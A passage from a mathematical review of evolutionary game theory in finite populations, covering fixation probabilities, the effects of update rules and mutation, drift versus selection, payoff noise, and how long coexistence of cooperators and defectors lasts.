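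Evolutionary stability of cooperation requires the conditions in the last two rows. In a large stag hunt, this is the easiest of the three meanings to satisfy. It needs only $x^*<2/3$, while $\rho_C>\rho_D$ needs $x^*<1/2$ and $\rho_C>1/N$ needs $x^*<1/3$. In a large snowdrift population, cooperation cannot be evolutionarily stable, because a lone defector always earns a higher payoff than the cooperators around it.

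Nowak and colleagues applied the law to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their cooperators play tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move, and their defectors always defect. If the payoffs for one round are $T=5$, $R=3$, $P=1$ and $S=0$, and a pair plays $n$ rounds on average, the total payoffs form a stag hunt with $x^*=1/(2n-3)$. By the law, a lone tit-for-tat player in a large population of defectors then has a better than neutral chance of taking over if $n>3$. The threshold rises to 6.75 rounds in a population of four and 10.5 in a population of three. With two players, tit-for-tat never does better than neutral, because it loses the first round to its only opponent and never makes up the loss.

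This result was important at the time because, in earlier explanations, several tit-for-tat players had to appear together or in a cluster. In an infinite population, tit-for-tat can spread only once its share exceeds $x^*$, but in a finite population selection can favour a single tit-for-tat player. "Favoured" here means only that the player's fixation probability is greater than $1/N$. A lone tit-for-tat player still usually dies out, and in a large population it nearly always does.

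### Weak selection and large populations

The derivation above assumed that $w$ is small and then that $N$ is large, and it is valid when $Nw$ is much smaller than 1. *The limits of weak selection and large population size* (Sample and Allen, 2016) shows that the order of these two assumptions matters. It first considers a mutant with constant fitness $1+s$ among residents of fitness 1. The mutant's fixation probability is about $1/N+s/2$ if selection becomes weak first. If the population becomes large first, the probability is about $s$ for a beneficial mutant and zero for any other. For example, a mutant with a 1% advantage takes over a population of ten with probability 0.105, close to the weak-selection value of $0.1+0.005$. In a population of 10,000, it takes over with probability 0.0099, close to the large-population value of 0.01.

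In games, the order of the limits can change whether $\rho_C$ exceeds $1/N$, as well as the value of $\rho_C$. If the population becomes large first, Sample and Allen find that $\rho_C>1/N$ requires, apart from borderline cases, both $S>P$ and $R+S\ge T+P$. No stag hunt meets the first condition, however small $x^*$ is. A lone cooperator starts at a disadvantage, and in a very large population the disadvantage lasts for so many steps that luck cannot overcome it. In a snowdrift game, the threshold for $x^*$ rises from one third to one half. But the condition for $\rho_C>\rho_D$ is the same in either order.

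In another example from Taylor and colleagues, the one-third law fails as the population grows. Their stag hunt has $R=2.9$, $S=1.8$, $T=2.2$ and $P=2$, so $x^*=2/9$, which is below a third. Under sufficiently weak selection, $\rho_C$ exceeds $1/N$ in every population of seven or more, but at $w=1$ it exceeds $1/N$ only in populations of 10 to 76.

Antal and Scheuring (2006), in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, calculated how the fixation probabilities $\rho_C$ and $\rho_D$ behave in large populations when fitness equals payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, $\rho_C$ shrinks exponentially with $N$. In the stag hunt, both $\rho_C$ and $\rho_D$ shrink exponentially. In by-product mutualism, $\rho_C$ approaches the constant $1-P/S$, the chance that a lone cooperator's descendants survive the early stage when they are few. In the snowdrift game, one of the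 two probabilities approaches a constant and the other shrinks exponentially, though the time to takeover grows exponentially with $N$.

### The winner can depend on the updating rule

Under weak selection, the choice of update rule has little effect on fixation probability. Traulsen, Pacheco and Nowak showed that the Moran and Fermi processes have the same $\gamma_j$ to first order in $w$. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) finds that the one-third law holds for general classes of Moran and pairwise comparison processes, if the linear term in selection intensity is enough to describe the fixation probability.

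Under strong selection, the Moran and Fermi processes can favour different strategies for the same payoffs. In the earlier snowdrift game with $T=4$, $R=3$, $S=2$ and $P=1$, still with $w=1$ but now with 100 individuals, $\rho_C$ is about 170 times as large as $\rho_D$ in the Moran process, but $\rho_D$ is about 7.4 times as large as $\rho_C$ in the Fermi process.

The Moran process compares fitnesses by their ratio and the Fermi process by their difference. A lone cooperator earns 2 while the defectors around it earn about 1, and a lone defector earns 4 while the cooperators around it earn about 3. The difference is about 1 in both cases, but the ratio is about 2 for the cooperator and $4/3$ for the defector, so the Moran process helps a rare cooperator much more than a rare defector. With these payoffs, the Moran process favours defectors in populations of up to 15 and cooperators from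 16 on, while the Fermi process favours defectors at every size.

The order of birth and death also affects the probability of fixation. A death-birth process reverses the order of the Moran process, so a random individual dies first and the others compete to fill the gap. *Most undirected random graphs are amplifiers of selection for Birth-death dynamics* (2015) points out that the two processes give different fixation probabilities even when everyone can meet everyone else, and that selection has less effect in the death-birth version. In a population of ten, a mutant with 10% higher fitness has a 14.8% chance of fixation in the Moran process and a 14.2% chance in the death-birth process. In a death-birth process with two individuals, the survivor always fills the gap, so fitness has no effect.

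Molina and Earn (2021) prove in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* that such differences do not always disappear when populations are large and mutants differ only slightly from the residents. They study a snowdrift game for groups of $n$ players, in which each player chooses how much to contribute to a shared benefit instead of either cooperating or defecting. For any population size, there are benefit and cost functions for which mutants with a slightly different contribution do worse than the residents while rare, but have a fixation probability above $1/N$. As in the stag hunt, the mutants do better than the residents once there are enough of them.

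Molina and Earn then keep the game fixed as the population grows. They show that for some games, whether selection favours the mutant's fixation still depends on the updating rule, however large the population is. Their definition of a rule requires only that the fitter type be expected to increase, so rules can differ in how strongly the population responds in each mixture of types. These differences can decide the outcome when the mutant does better in some mixtures and worse in others. They also give a condition on the game under which every such rule agrees in a sufficiently large population, so the infinite-population prediction can still hold for some games.

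### Rare mutation and the long-run share of cooperation

When mutations are rare, a population spends nearly all its time as either all cooperators or all defectors, because a mutant's descendants usually take over or die out before the next mutant appears. The two fixation probabilities then determine how much of the time the population cooperates.

Suppose a mutant appears with probability $\mu$ per step, whichever strategy the population has. An all-defector population becomes all-cooperator at a rate of $\mu\rho_C$ per step, and the reverse happens at a rate of $\mu\rho_D$. In the long run there must be as many switches in one direction as in the other. If $s$ is the share of time in the all-cooperator state, then $s\,\mu\rho_D=(1-s)\,\mu\rho_C$, and so

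$$s=\frac{\rho_C}{\rho_C+\rho_D}.$$

In *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, Fudenberg and Imhof (2006) proved that this calculation gives the correct limit as mutation becomes rare. The two-strategy formula is a special case of their theorem. In *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"*, McAvoy (2015) gave another proof, which also covers some processes where mutation cannot connect every state to every other. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) extends the method to games between members of separate populations.

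For the donation game with ten individuals, the share of time spent cooperating is $0.0941/(0.0941+0.1061)=0.47$. If a mutant appears once in 10,000 steps on average, the population alternates between defecting for about 106,000 steps and cooperating for about 94,000, rather than holding a steady mix with 47% cooperators. Chance alone would give each strategy half the time, so selection reduces cooperation's share by only three percentage points.

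In the Fermi process the share has a simple form,

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,w[c(N-1)+b]}},$$

which with the same $b$, $c$ and $w$ falls to 27% in a population of 100 and to less than 0.01% in a population of 1,000, where drift no longer outweighs selection.

The mutation rate cancels out of $s$ only because it is the same in both directions. Fudenberg and Imhof stress that unequal rates change the result even when both are tiny. If defectors mutated into cooperators at twice the reverse rate, the share of cooperation in the ten-player example would be 64%, although selection would still favour defectors. In a learning model, where a mutation stands for a mistake or an experiment, there is often no good reason to assume the two rates are equal.

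How rare mutation must be for the approximation to hold depends on the game. Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, measured the approximation's error as the difference between the true long-run distribution and the one confined to the two one-strategy states. Except in games with a stable coexistence point, it is enough for $\mu$ to be well below $1/(N\ln N)$, which is about 0.04 for ten individuals and 0.002 for a hundred. The margin must be large, because a population of ten under the Fermi rule without selection (a case close to the donation example) is still mixed about 5% of the time when $\mu=0.001$. At $\mu=0.0001$ this falls to about 0.6%.

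In a snowdrift game the requirement is far stricter, because selection holds the population near the coexistence point for so long that a second mutation usually arrives before the first has spread or disappeared. Wu and colleagues find that $\mu$ must be below a value of the order of $e^{-N}/\sqrt N$. This is about 1 in 70,000 for ten individuals and around $4\times10^{-45}$ for a hundred, which no real mutation rate could meet. The bound applies to a fixed selection intensity $w$. If $w$ shrinks as the population grows, so that $Nw$ stays near 1, the milder condition is enough for the snowdrift game too.

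## When drift outweighs selection

In the donation game above, cooperation's long-run share was about 47% in a population of ten but less than 0.01% in a population of 1,000, with the same payoffs and selection intensity. Evolution in the small population is nearly neutral because drift outweighs the fitness difference between the types, so the fitter type takes over only slightly more often than it would by chance. How small a population must be for this to happen depends on how much payoff a cooperator gives up.

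### Selection and drift over many generations

Cremer and colleagues worked out the answer for a prisoner's dilemma in which defectors are fitter than cooperators by the same amount $c$, whatever the proportion of each. This $c$ corresponds to $wc$ in the earlier sections, so the donation game with a payoff cost of 1 and $w=0.01$ has $c=0.01$ here.

Let $x$ be the share of cooperators and count time in generations of $N$ births and deaths. In one generation, the mean change in $x$ and the variance of that change are about

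$$\alpha(x) = -c\,x(1-x), \qquad \beta(x) = \frac{2}{N}\,x(1-x).$$

At an even split with $c=0.01$, selection lowers the cooperators' share by 0.25 percentage points per generation. Drift typically shifts it much more, by about 2 points even among 1,000 individuals and by 16 points among 20.

Selection catches up because it always pushes the same way. Its effect grows in proportion to time, while random shifts partly cancel and grow only with the square root of time. Among 1,000 individuals, each force alone would move the share by about 20 points in 80 generations, and after that selection is ahead. Drift would need some 500 generations to cover the 50 points to either end. Among 20 individuals it covers them in about ten generations, in which time selection moves the share by only 2.5 points. (These figures ignore the slowing of both forces near the ends.)

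The chance $\phi(x)$ that cooperators take over follows from the same two terms. As in the exact calculation for the Moran process, its expected value cannot change from one moment to the next, which gives

$$\alpha\,\phi' + \tfrac12\beta\,\phi'' = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \phi'' = Nc\,\phi'.$$

The factor $x(1-x)$ cancels. With $\phi(0)=0$ and $\phi(1)=1$, the solution is

$$\phi(x) = \frac{e^{Ncx}-1}{e^{Nc}-1}, \qquad \phi\!\left(\tfrac12\right) = \frac{1}{1+e^{Nc/2}}.$$

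From an even split, only the product $Nc$ matters. For $c=0.01$:

| $N$ | $Nc$ | Takeover from an even split | Takeover by one cooperator | Neutral value $1/N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| 250 | 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.0009 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.007 | 0.0000005 | 0.001 |

The approximation leaves out the extra disadvantage $b/(N-1)$ that cooperators have because nobody plays against themselves. With $b=0.03$, including it lowers the first entry only from 0.475 to 0.471.

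### The boundary at 2.5/c

Takeover chances fade smoothly as $Nc$ grows and give no obvious place to draw a line. Cremer and colleagues drew it with the absorption time $T$ instead, which satisfies

$$\alpha\,T' + \tfrac12\beta\,T'' = -1,$$

because the expected wait shortens by one generation with every generation that passes. Without selection, the solution from an even split is $T = N\ln 2$, so doubling the population doubles the time. When selection dominates, cooperators decline at a nearly constant rate $c$ once they are rare, and a population that shrinks exponentially takes a time proportional to the logarithm of its starting size to disappear. For large $Nc$ the solution approaches $(\ln Nc + 0.58)/c$. With $c=0.01$, the full solution gives these times:

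| $N$ | Mean absorption time, in generations | Without selection |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 14 |
| 250 | 156 | 173 |
| 1,000 | 317 | 693 |
| 10,000 | 521 | 6,931 |

The growth changes from linear to logarithmic at a population size of about

$$N_e = \frac{2.5}{c}.$$

The dependence on $1/c$ is exact within this approximation, because multiplying the equation for $T$ by $c$ leaves $cT$ and $Nc$ as its only variables. The number 2.5 comes from inspecting the resulting curve. Cremer and colleagues note that the threshold resembles a condition that Motoo Kimura, Tomoko Ohta and others had derived in population genetics for genes with a constant fitness advantage.

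They checked the curve against simulations of the Moran process that began with equal numbers of both types, at costs of $c = 0.1$, $0.01$, $0.001$ and $0.0001$. The boundary moved as predicted, from 25 individuals at the highest cost to 25,000 at the lowest, and after rescaling, the results for all four costs fell on a single curve. In single runs with 1,000 individuals, the cooperators soon died out at $c = 0.1$ but persisted at $c = 0.001$. The formula gives mean absorption times of 52 and 681 generations for these two cases.

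The transition is gradual, although Cremer and colleagues call it "notably sharp" when describing a plot with logarithmic axes that cover several orders of magnitude. From an even split, cooperators' chance of taking over is 0.38 at $Nc=1$, 0.22 at 2.5 and 0.08 at 5. At the boundary, $Nc=2.5$, defectors already win three and a half times as often as cooperators. The two types have nearly equal chances only when $Nc$ is well below 1.

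The same method covers the other games. Absorption time grows linearly with $N$ when

$$|T-R| + |S-P| < \frac{5}{N},$$

where $T$ is again the temptation payoff. With $T-R=P-S=c$ this is the 2.5 rule once more. Outside this region the time grows logarithmically in most of the prisoner's dilemma and exponentially in most of the snowdrift game.

The absorption time grows as $\sqrt N$ along the border between those two games, where $S$ is close to $P$. A cooperator there earns less than a defector would only when it meets another cooperator, so selection against cooperators weakens as they become rare, and drift determines when the last few disappear. Cremer and colleagues count this region as neutral too, although cooperators on the prisoner's-dilemma side are certain to lose in a large population. A long absorption time therefore doesn't always mean that cooperators have a good chance of winning.

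### Whether drift resolves the dilemma

Cremer and colleagues conclude from these results that fluctuations provide "a surprisingly simple way to partly resolve social dilemmas". In their account, cooperators may take over by luck, and even if they don't, they last for a time proportional to $N$ instead of $\ln N$. Cremer and colleagues particularly emphasize this longer survival because in nature the payoffs may change before either type has died out.

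Drift does help cooperators take over when they are at a disadvantage, but it would help any inferior trait in the same way. From an even split, cooperators win less than half the time whenever cooperation has a positive cost, and drift can only bring their chance closer to half. Drift also lowers their chance of winning when they have the advantage. In by-product mutualism with cooperators 1% fitter than defectors, cooperators win from an even split 99.3% of the time in a population of 1,000 but 52.5% of the time in a population of 20.

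Starting from an even split also helps cooperators, because half the population already cooperates. A lone cooperator among defectors takes over with a probability of at most about $1/N$. With $c=0.001$ and 1,000 individuals, which is within the neutral region, the probability is about 1 in 1,700. Mutation can keep introducing cooperators, but it can also keep introducing defectors into a population of cooperators, and each of those defectors is more likely to take over than a lone cooperator is among defectors.

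The argument about time is weaker than it looks. It compares populations of the same size, where cooperation lasts longer because its cost is lower. If the cost stays the same and the population shrinks, drift becomes stronger and the mixture ends sooner. At $c=0.01$, going from 1,000 individuals to 20 cuts the mean absorption time from 317 generations to 14. Weak selection, rather than strong drift, therefore prolongs coexistence in the neutral region.

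All of this also depends on weak selection. At a fitness cost of 0.1 the boundary falls to 25 individuals, and at 0.5 it would be five, too few for an approximation that treats $x$ as continuous. In the ten-player donation game with $b=3$ and $c=1$ under the Fermi rule, five cooperators replace five defectors 48% of the time at $w=0.01$ but 0.13% of the time at $w=1$. In the limit of infinitely strong selection, Traulsen and Hauert find that cooperators never take over unless everyone already cooperates.

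### Payoffs that fluctuate for everyone at once

Demographic noise affects individuals separately. A drought or a market crash changes the rewards of everyone together. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, added such environmental noise to the standard model. At each step they draw a random number $\xi$ with mean 0 and variance 1, and the whole population plays with the payoffs

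$$\begin{pmatrix} R & S\\ T & P\end{pmatrix} + \frac{\xi}{\sqrt w}\begin{pmatrix}\sigma_R & \sigma_S\\ \sigma_T & \sigma_P\end{pmatrix}.$$

The $\sigma$ values set how strongly each payoff fluctuates. Fitness is $e^{w\pi}$, and strategies spread by the Moran process. Good and bad draws are equally likely, so the average payoffs equal those of the ordinary game. The factor $1/\sqrt w$ makes the noise large enough to matter when selection is weak.

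What counts is how much the noise changes the payoff gap between a cooperator and a defector. When both meet a cooperator, the gap fluctuates by $\eta_C=\sigma_R-\sigma_T$. When both meet a defector, it fluctuates by $\eta_D=\sigma_S-\sigma_P$. In a large population, Wang and colleagues' result becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = w\,x(1-x)\Big[\pi_C-\pi_D+\big(\tfrac12-x\big)\big(\eta_C\,x+\eta_D(1-x)\big)^2\Big].$$

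The new term is positive when cooperators are in the minority and negative when they are in the majority, so noise helps the rarer type. In a donation game, this noise can create a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. Cooperators cannot be the majority in that mixture, because at $x=\tfrac12$ the new term is zero and defectors still earn $c$ more.

A small population can do better. Wang and colleagues show that under weak selection a lone cooperator takes over more often than a lone defector, $\rho_C>\rho_D$, when

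$$\eta_D^2-\eta_C^2 > 6\,\big[(T+P)-(R+S)\big],$$

which for the donation game is $\eta_D^2-\eta_C^2 > 12c$. With rare mutation, the population then spends more than half its time cooperating. Without payoff noise the left side is zero, so the condition fails at every population size. In their words, "demographic noise alone cannot make cooperation favored", while the two kinds of noise together can.

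The number 12 comes from weighting all mixtures equally when comparing $\rho_C$ with $\rho_D$, as described in the previous section. Averaged over all $x$ from 0 to 1, the noise term in the equation is $(\eta_D^2-\eta_C^2)/12$, and the payoff disadvantage of cooperators is $c$. Cooperators have the advantage if the averaged noise term exceeds $c$. This requires stronger noise in encounters with defectors, so that noise helps rare cooperators more than rare defectors.

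Drift is essential because it carries the population through all the mixtures. Suppose that $\eta_C=0$ and $\eta_D^2=12c$, exactly at the threshold. A very large population settles at about 32% cooperators, but a small one eventually leaves this mixture. A single mutant is equally likely to take over whether it is a cooperator or a defector.

Wang and colleagues also computed exact fixation probabilities for a prisoner's dilemma with $N=100$ and $w=0.1$, and found a range of noise structures for which $\rho_C$ exceeds $\rho_D$. Their formulas for small $w$ give a different threshold for each test of whether selection favours cooperation. In a donation game with $\eta_C=0$:

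| Test | Noise needed |
|---|---|
| $\rho_C>1/N$ | $\eta_D^2>6.7c$ |
| $\rho_C>\rho_D$ | $\eta_D^2>12c$ |
| $\rho_D<1/N$ | $\eta_D^2>60c$ |

Even the highest of these does not make cooperation evolutionarily stable. A lone defector among cooperators still earns more on average than they do, and because the defector is rare, any noise in encounters with cooperators helps it further.

### Why unbiased noise helps the rarer type

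Suppose cooperators make up 10% of a population and on average have the same fitness as defectors. In a good step their relative fitness doubles, and in a bad step it halves. The chance that a cooperator reproduces next is

$$\frac{0.1\times2}{0.1\times2+0.9}=0.182 \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{0.1\times0.5}{0.1\times0.5+0.9}=0.053,$$

which averages 0.117, more than the 0.1 they would have without noise. A rare type has plenty of room to gain in good steps and little to lose in bad ones. At 90% cooperators the same calculation gives 0.883, and the defectors benefit.

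*Fluctuating resource availability stabilizes coexistence beyond the oscillatory tragedy of the commons* (Chen, Guan and Wu, 2026) describes this nonlinear rule for choosing a parent as a ratchet that turns unbiased input into biased output. In its model, cooperators restore a shared resource whose availability fluctuates, and defectors deplete it. In simulations with 40,000 individuals, stronger fluctuations damped the cycles of abundance and depletion. The program added a mutant whenever one strategy had died out, so these simulations provide evidence only about coexistence.

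The ratchet affects cooperation under the Moran process but not under pairwise comparison, the other standard rule described at the start. Under pairwise comparison, the chance that one individual copies another depends only on their payoff difference, however rare either type is. Good and bad draws therefore cancel, and Wang and colleagues find that the noise has no effect on the dynamics. The death-birth process behaves like the Moran process in large populations.

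The effect of payoff noise also depends on how payoffs translate into fitness. With exponential fitness, only the noise in the payoff gap matters. If fitness rises linearly with payoff, a strategy with steadier payoffs also gains an advantage, because a drop in payoff lowers fitness proportionally more than an equal rise increases it. Kroumi and Lessard (2023), in *Evolutionary game with stochastic payoffs in a finite island model*, studied a population divided into many small groups, where survival is proportional to 1 plus the payoff. They found that a strategy's fixation probability generally rises when its own payoffs vary less or its rival's vary more, which can make cooperators more likely to fix than defectors.

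### How much noise it takes

The effect of noise depends on its structure as well as its strength. If every payoff in the donation game fluctuates in proportion to its size, $\eta_C$ and $\eta_D$ are equal, and no amount of noise satisfies Wang and colleagues' condition. Such noise can still prolong coexistence. A large population has a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors once $k^2c>2$, where $k$ is the ratio of each $\sigma$ to its payoff, but the noise gives cooperators no advantage over defectors in taking over the population.

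Proportional noise can nevertheless make cooperators far more likely to take over. Assaf, Mobilia and Roberts (2013), in *Cooperation dilemma in finite populations under fluctuating environments*, let the intensity of selection fluctuate in a prisoner's dilemma. The cooperators' chance of taking over usually falls exponentially as population size increases, but with strong, rapid fluctuations it fell much more slowly, as a power law. In one of their examples, a quarter of the population cooperates at the start, and cooperating lowers fitness by 1% on average. For 2,000 individuals, their formula gives cooperators a chance of about 3 in 10 million without the fluctuations and 6 in 10,000 with them. Drift alone, with no selection, would give 1 in 4.

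Even with the right structure, the noise must be large. If the payoff cost is 1, $w=0.01$, and only the sucker's payoff fluctuates, with a mean of $-1$, its standard deviation must exceed 35. Offsetting a fitness cost of 1% therefore takes noise so large that a typical draw multiplies or divides a lone cooperator's fitness by about 1.4. At $w=0.1$, a standard deviation of 11 is enough. For a given amount of payoff noise, stronger selection thus makes the condition easier to meet, the opposite of its usual effect in a prisoner's dilemma.

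The shocks need not be independent from one step to the next. Wang and colleagues find similar behaviour in large populations as long as each shock fades in far fewer than $N$ steps. They leave open how often real payoffs fluctuate in the required way, which they regard as largely a question for measurement.

Their statement about demographic noise is also limited to populations of constant size in which each step brings one birth and one death. *The arrow of evolution when the offspring variance is large* (2022) studies populations whose size varies and whose members can differ greatly in how many offspring they leave. In these populations, demographic noise can favour the fixation of cooperators even in a constant environment, if the variance in offspring number arising from the game is large enough relative to its mean.

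## Coexistence as a temporary state, and how long it lasts

In a snowdrift game, how long cooperators and defectors coexist before drift eliminates one of them depends very strongly on population size. With the same payoffs and selection intensity, coexistence can last a few dozen generations or billions.

### Settling, fluctuating, ending

Take a snowdrift game with $T=1.7$, $R=1$, $S=0.3$ and $P=0$, played under the Fermi rule with $w=1$. To keep the formulas short, Assaf and Mobilia calculate payoffs as if individuals could also meet themselves. With that simplification the payoff difference is

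$$\pi_C-\pi_D = 0.3-x,$$

and the coexistence point is $x^*=0.3$.

In a population of 100 that starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, selection reduces the number of cooperators towards the coexistence point, at about 30. Near that point, the remaining distance shrinks by a factor of $e$ every 9.5 generations. The number of cooperators then fluctuates around 30 with a standard deviation of about 10, as selection keeps pulling it back. After 917 generations on average, chance eliminates one of the types, almost always the cooperators.

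The final decline that ends coexistence is short compared with the time the mixture lasts, so for most of that time there is no sign that coexistence will end. The most probable path to the loss of one type is the reverse of the path along which selection would bring the population back. In this example, selection takes about 30 generations to raise the number of cooperators from one to 20, so a typical final decline from 20 to one also takes about 30.

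Physicists call such a state metastable. *WKB theory of large deviations in stochastic populations* (Assaf and Meerson, 2016) describes it as a distribution from which probability slowly leaks into the absorbing states. The term fits only if this leak is slow compared with the time the population takes to settle into the state. That is clearly so for 100 individuals, but with 20 the same mixture lasts 36 generations on average, not much longer than it takes to form.

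### The quasi-stationary distribution

Imagine a very large number of separate populations, all playing this game. From time to time we discard those that have lost a strategy and count the cooperators in the rest. Fewer and fewer populations remain, but after a while the proportions of them with 28, 29 or 30 cooperators stop changing. These proportions are the quasi-stationary distribution. Its entry $\pi_j$ is the probability that a population has $j$ cooperators, given that it is still mixed. (The subscript distinguishes it from a payoff, $\pi_C$ or $\pi_D$.)

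In terms of the matrix $Q$, which holds the one-step probabilities between mixed states, the distribution satisfies

$$\pi Q = \left(1-\frac1\tau\right)\pi .$$

One more step shrinks the whole distribution by the same factor and leaves its shape alone. A mixed population can end only from a state with a single cooperator or a single defector, so the loss rate is the probability flow through those two exits:

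$$\frac1\tau = T^-_1\,\pi_1 + T^+_{N-1}\,\pi_{N-1}.$$

The first term is the flow into all-defection, and the second is the flow into all-cooperation. Each term's share of the total is the chance of that outcome.

Because the rate is constant, the probability that a settled mixture survives another $t$ steps is about $e^{-t/\tau}$, however long it has already lasted. In the population of 100, about 10% of settled mixtures end within the next 100 generations and 11% last more than 2,000.

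The neutral population of four from the section on absorbing states provides a check. Its quasi-stationary distribution gives each of the three mixtures probability $1/3$, so the loss rate is $\tfrac{3}{16}\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac{3}{16}\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac18$ per step. After 30 steps, $(7/8)^{30}$, or 1.8%, of the mixed populations remain mixed, which matches the fall from 8% after 20 steps to 0.15% after 50.

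A neutral Moran population of any size also has a flat distribution, with a loss rate of $2/N^2$ per step. It is not metastable, because it takes about $N^2/4$ steps to approach this distribution and only about $N^2/2$ to lose a strategy. Many populations therefore lose a strategy while their composition still depends on the starting mix.

### The barrier to each end

To find the loss rate we need $\pi_1$ and $\pi_{N-1}$, which are tiny when the mixture is long-lived. Since hardly any probability leaks out, the traffic between neighbouring mixtures nearly balances:

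$$\pi_j\,T^+_j \approx \pi_{j+1}\,T^-_{j+1}.$$

Each step down from the coexistence point therefore multiplies the probability by roughly $T^-/T^+$, which is below 1 because selection pushes upwards there. Multiplying all the ratios between $x^*$ and zero is the same as adding their logarithms, and for large $N$ the sum becomes $N$ times an integral. This gives one barrier for each end:

$$B_0=\int_0^{x^*}\ln\frac{T^+}{T^-}\,dx, \qquad B_1=\int_{x^*}^{1}\ln\frac{T^-}{T^+}\,dx .$$

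The flow into all-defection is proportional to $e^{-NB_0}$ and the flow into all-cooperation to $e^{-NB_1}$, apart from factors that vary much more slowly with $N$. The larger flow sets the lifetime, so

$$\tau \sim e^{\,N\min(B_0,\,B_1)} .$$

Assaf and Mobilia derived this result, including the slower factors, with the WKB method. Wentzel, Kramers and Brillouin developed the method for quantum mechanics, where it gives the chance that a particle tunnels through an energy barrier. When there are only two strategies and one individual changes at a time, the balanced-traffic argument gives the same exponent. The WKB method is more useful in models where several individuals change at once, because those models have no exact formula.

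Under the Fermi rule $\ln(T^+/T^-)$ is simply $w$ times the payoff difference, so in the example the barriers are the areas of two triangles:

$$B_0=\int_0^{0.3}(0.3-x)\,dx=0.045, \qquad B_1=\int_{0.3}^{1}(x-0.3)\,dx=0.245 .$$

The lower barrier leads to the loss of cooperators. The table compares the full Assaf–Mobilia formula with exact absorption times, each the sum of the expected times spent in every mixture. All populations start at the coexistence point, and times are in generations.

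| $N$ | $e^{0.045N}$ | Lifetime, formula | Lifetime, exact | Without selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5 | 42 | 36 | 23 |
| 100 | 90 | 714 | 917 | 121 |
| 500 | 5.9 billion | 21 billion | 22 billion | 610 |

With 20 individuals, selection prolongs coexistence by little more than half. The formula can't be expected to be accurate there, because it assumes that $N$ times each barrier is much larger than 1, and for the lower barrier that product is only 0.9. With 100 individuals the formula's estimate is about a fifth too low, and with 500 it is within 5%. For bacteria that divide every 20 minutes, 22 billion generations would take more than 800,000 years.

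If individuals cannot encounter themselves, as in the earlier sections, the coexistence point is lower by one cooperator. In large populations this shortens the lifetime by about a fifth but does not change the barriers.

### What multiplies the exponential

For this game, the large-$N$ formula is $\tau\approx 79\sqrt N\,e^{0.045N}$ steps. The factor of 79 is large enough to matter in small populations.

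The $\sqrt N$ comes from the spread in the population's composition, which has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt N$ individuals, so the population spends only a fraction $1/\sqrt{2\pi N}$ of its time at any one composition near the peak. At the coexistence point, only 10.5% of steps remove a cooperator, which makes the lifetime about 9.5 times longer. States with one cooperator are only $1-e^{-0.3}$, or 26%, as common as they would be if gains and losses of cooperators balanced, because a population that loses its last cooperator never regains one. This lengthens the lifetime by another factor of 3.9. Replacing a sum over whole individuals with an integral contributes the remaining factor of 0.86.

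When time is measured in generations of $N$ steps rather than in single steps, the factor $\sqrt N$ becomes $1/\sqrt N$. A plot of lifetimes against population size can therefore look different in the two units when $N$ is small, although the exponential factor dominates in both as $N$ grows.

Assaf and Mobilia compared their formulas with numerical solutions of the Moran process, mostly for a game with $R=0.1$, $S=0.7$, $T=0.6$ and $P=0.2$. The formulas closely matched the numerical lifetimes and the whole quasi-stationary distribution. With 150 individuals and $w=0.4$, the distribution resembled a bell curve near its peak but not in its tails. Because the tails determine the lifetime, fitting a bell curve to the common fluctuations and extrapolating it to the ends could give the wrong lifetime.

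The formulas also assume that the population reaches the mixture. Mobilia and Assaf (2009), in *Fixation in Evolutionary Games under Non-Vanishing Selection*, confirmed numerically that the mixture's lifetime hardly depends on the starting numbers, provided that neither type starts out too rare. In the example, a lone cooperator among 99 defectors is too rare, because the number of cooperators then has a 22% chance of ever reaching 30. The chance is 68% starting from five cooperators and 87% starting from ten.

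### Which strategy disappears

For any snowdrift game under the Fermi rule, let $G=(S-P)+(T-R)$. The barriers become

$$B_0=\tfrac12\,wG\,(x^*)^2, \qquad B_1=\tfrac12\,wG\,(1-x^*)^2 .$$

The Moran process has the same barriers when $w$ is small. The strategy that is rarer at the coexistence point has the lower barrier, so it is usually the one lost. For fixed $w$ and $G$, this barrier is proportional to the square of the minority's share, which makes uneven mixtures fragile. A mixture with a 10% minority needs 25 times as many individuals as an even split to get the same exponent.

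In the example with $x^*=0.3$, cooperators starting from the coexistence point take over in 3.7% of populations of 20. In populations of 100, their chance is about 1 in 180 million, so defectors will almost certainly take over eventually, but the time this takes is uncertain.

Chance can also end coexistence in favour of cooperators. In the snowdrift game, if the effort of shovelling equals a quarter of the benefit of getting home, 86% of an infinite population cooperates. With $b=1$ and $w=1$, the barrier to losing defectors is only 0.0089. A population of 100 would hardly sustain the mixture, and most populations of that size would soon consist entirely of cooperators. $N$ times the barrier reaches 10 only at about 1,100 individuals.

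Antal and Scheuring saw the same effect in Moran populations with $S=4$, $T=3$, $P=1$ and various values of $R$ below 3. The closer $R$ was to $T$, the larger the population had to be before the fixation time grew exponentially with its size. In small populations, takeover could even be faster than without selection. This happens because the barrier $B_1$ shrinks to zero as the advantage of defecting against a cooperator, $T-R$, approaches zero.

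The rarer strategy usually disappears first, but not always. Under strong selection the Moran process depends on the ratio of payoffs, and the two barriers are no longer areas of triangles. With $T=4.2$, $R=3$, $S=2$, $P=1$ and $w=1$, cooperators make up 45% of the mixture, but the barrier to losing them ($B_0=0.129$) is higher than the barrier to losing defectors ($B_1=0.103$). In a large population the defectors therefore disappear first, even though they are the majority.

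Assaf and Mobilia also give separate "conditional" fixation times for the two strategies, which are easy to misread. Each is the reciprocal of the flow through one exit, or how long the wait would be if the other exit were closed. For cooperators in the example with 100 individuals, this is more than $10^{13}$ steps. But populations in which cooperators win wait only about 92,000 steps on average, the same as those in which defectors win, because both exits are always open and the time of loss doesn't depend on which one the population takes.

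### Does the quasi-stationary distribution always matter?

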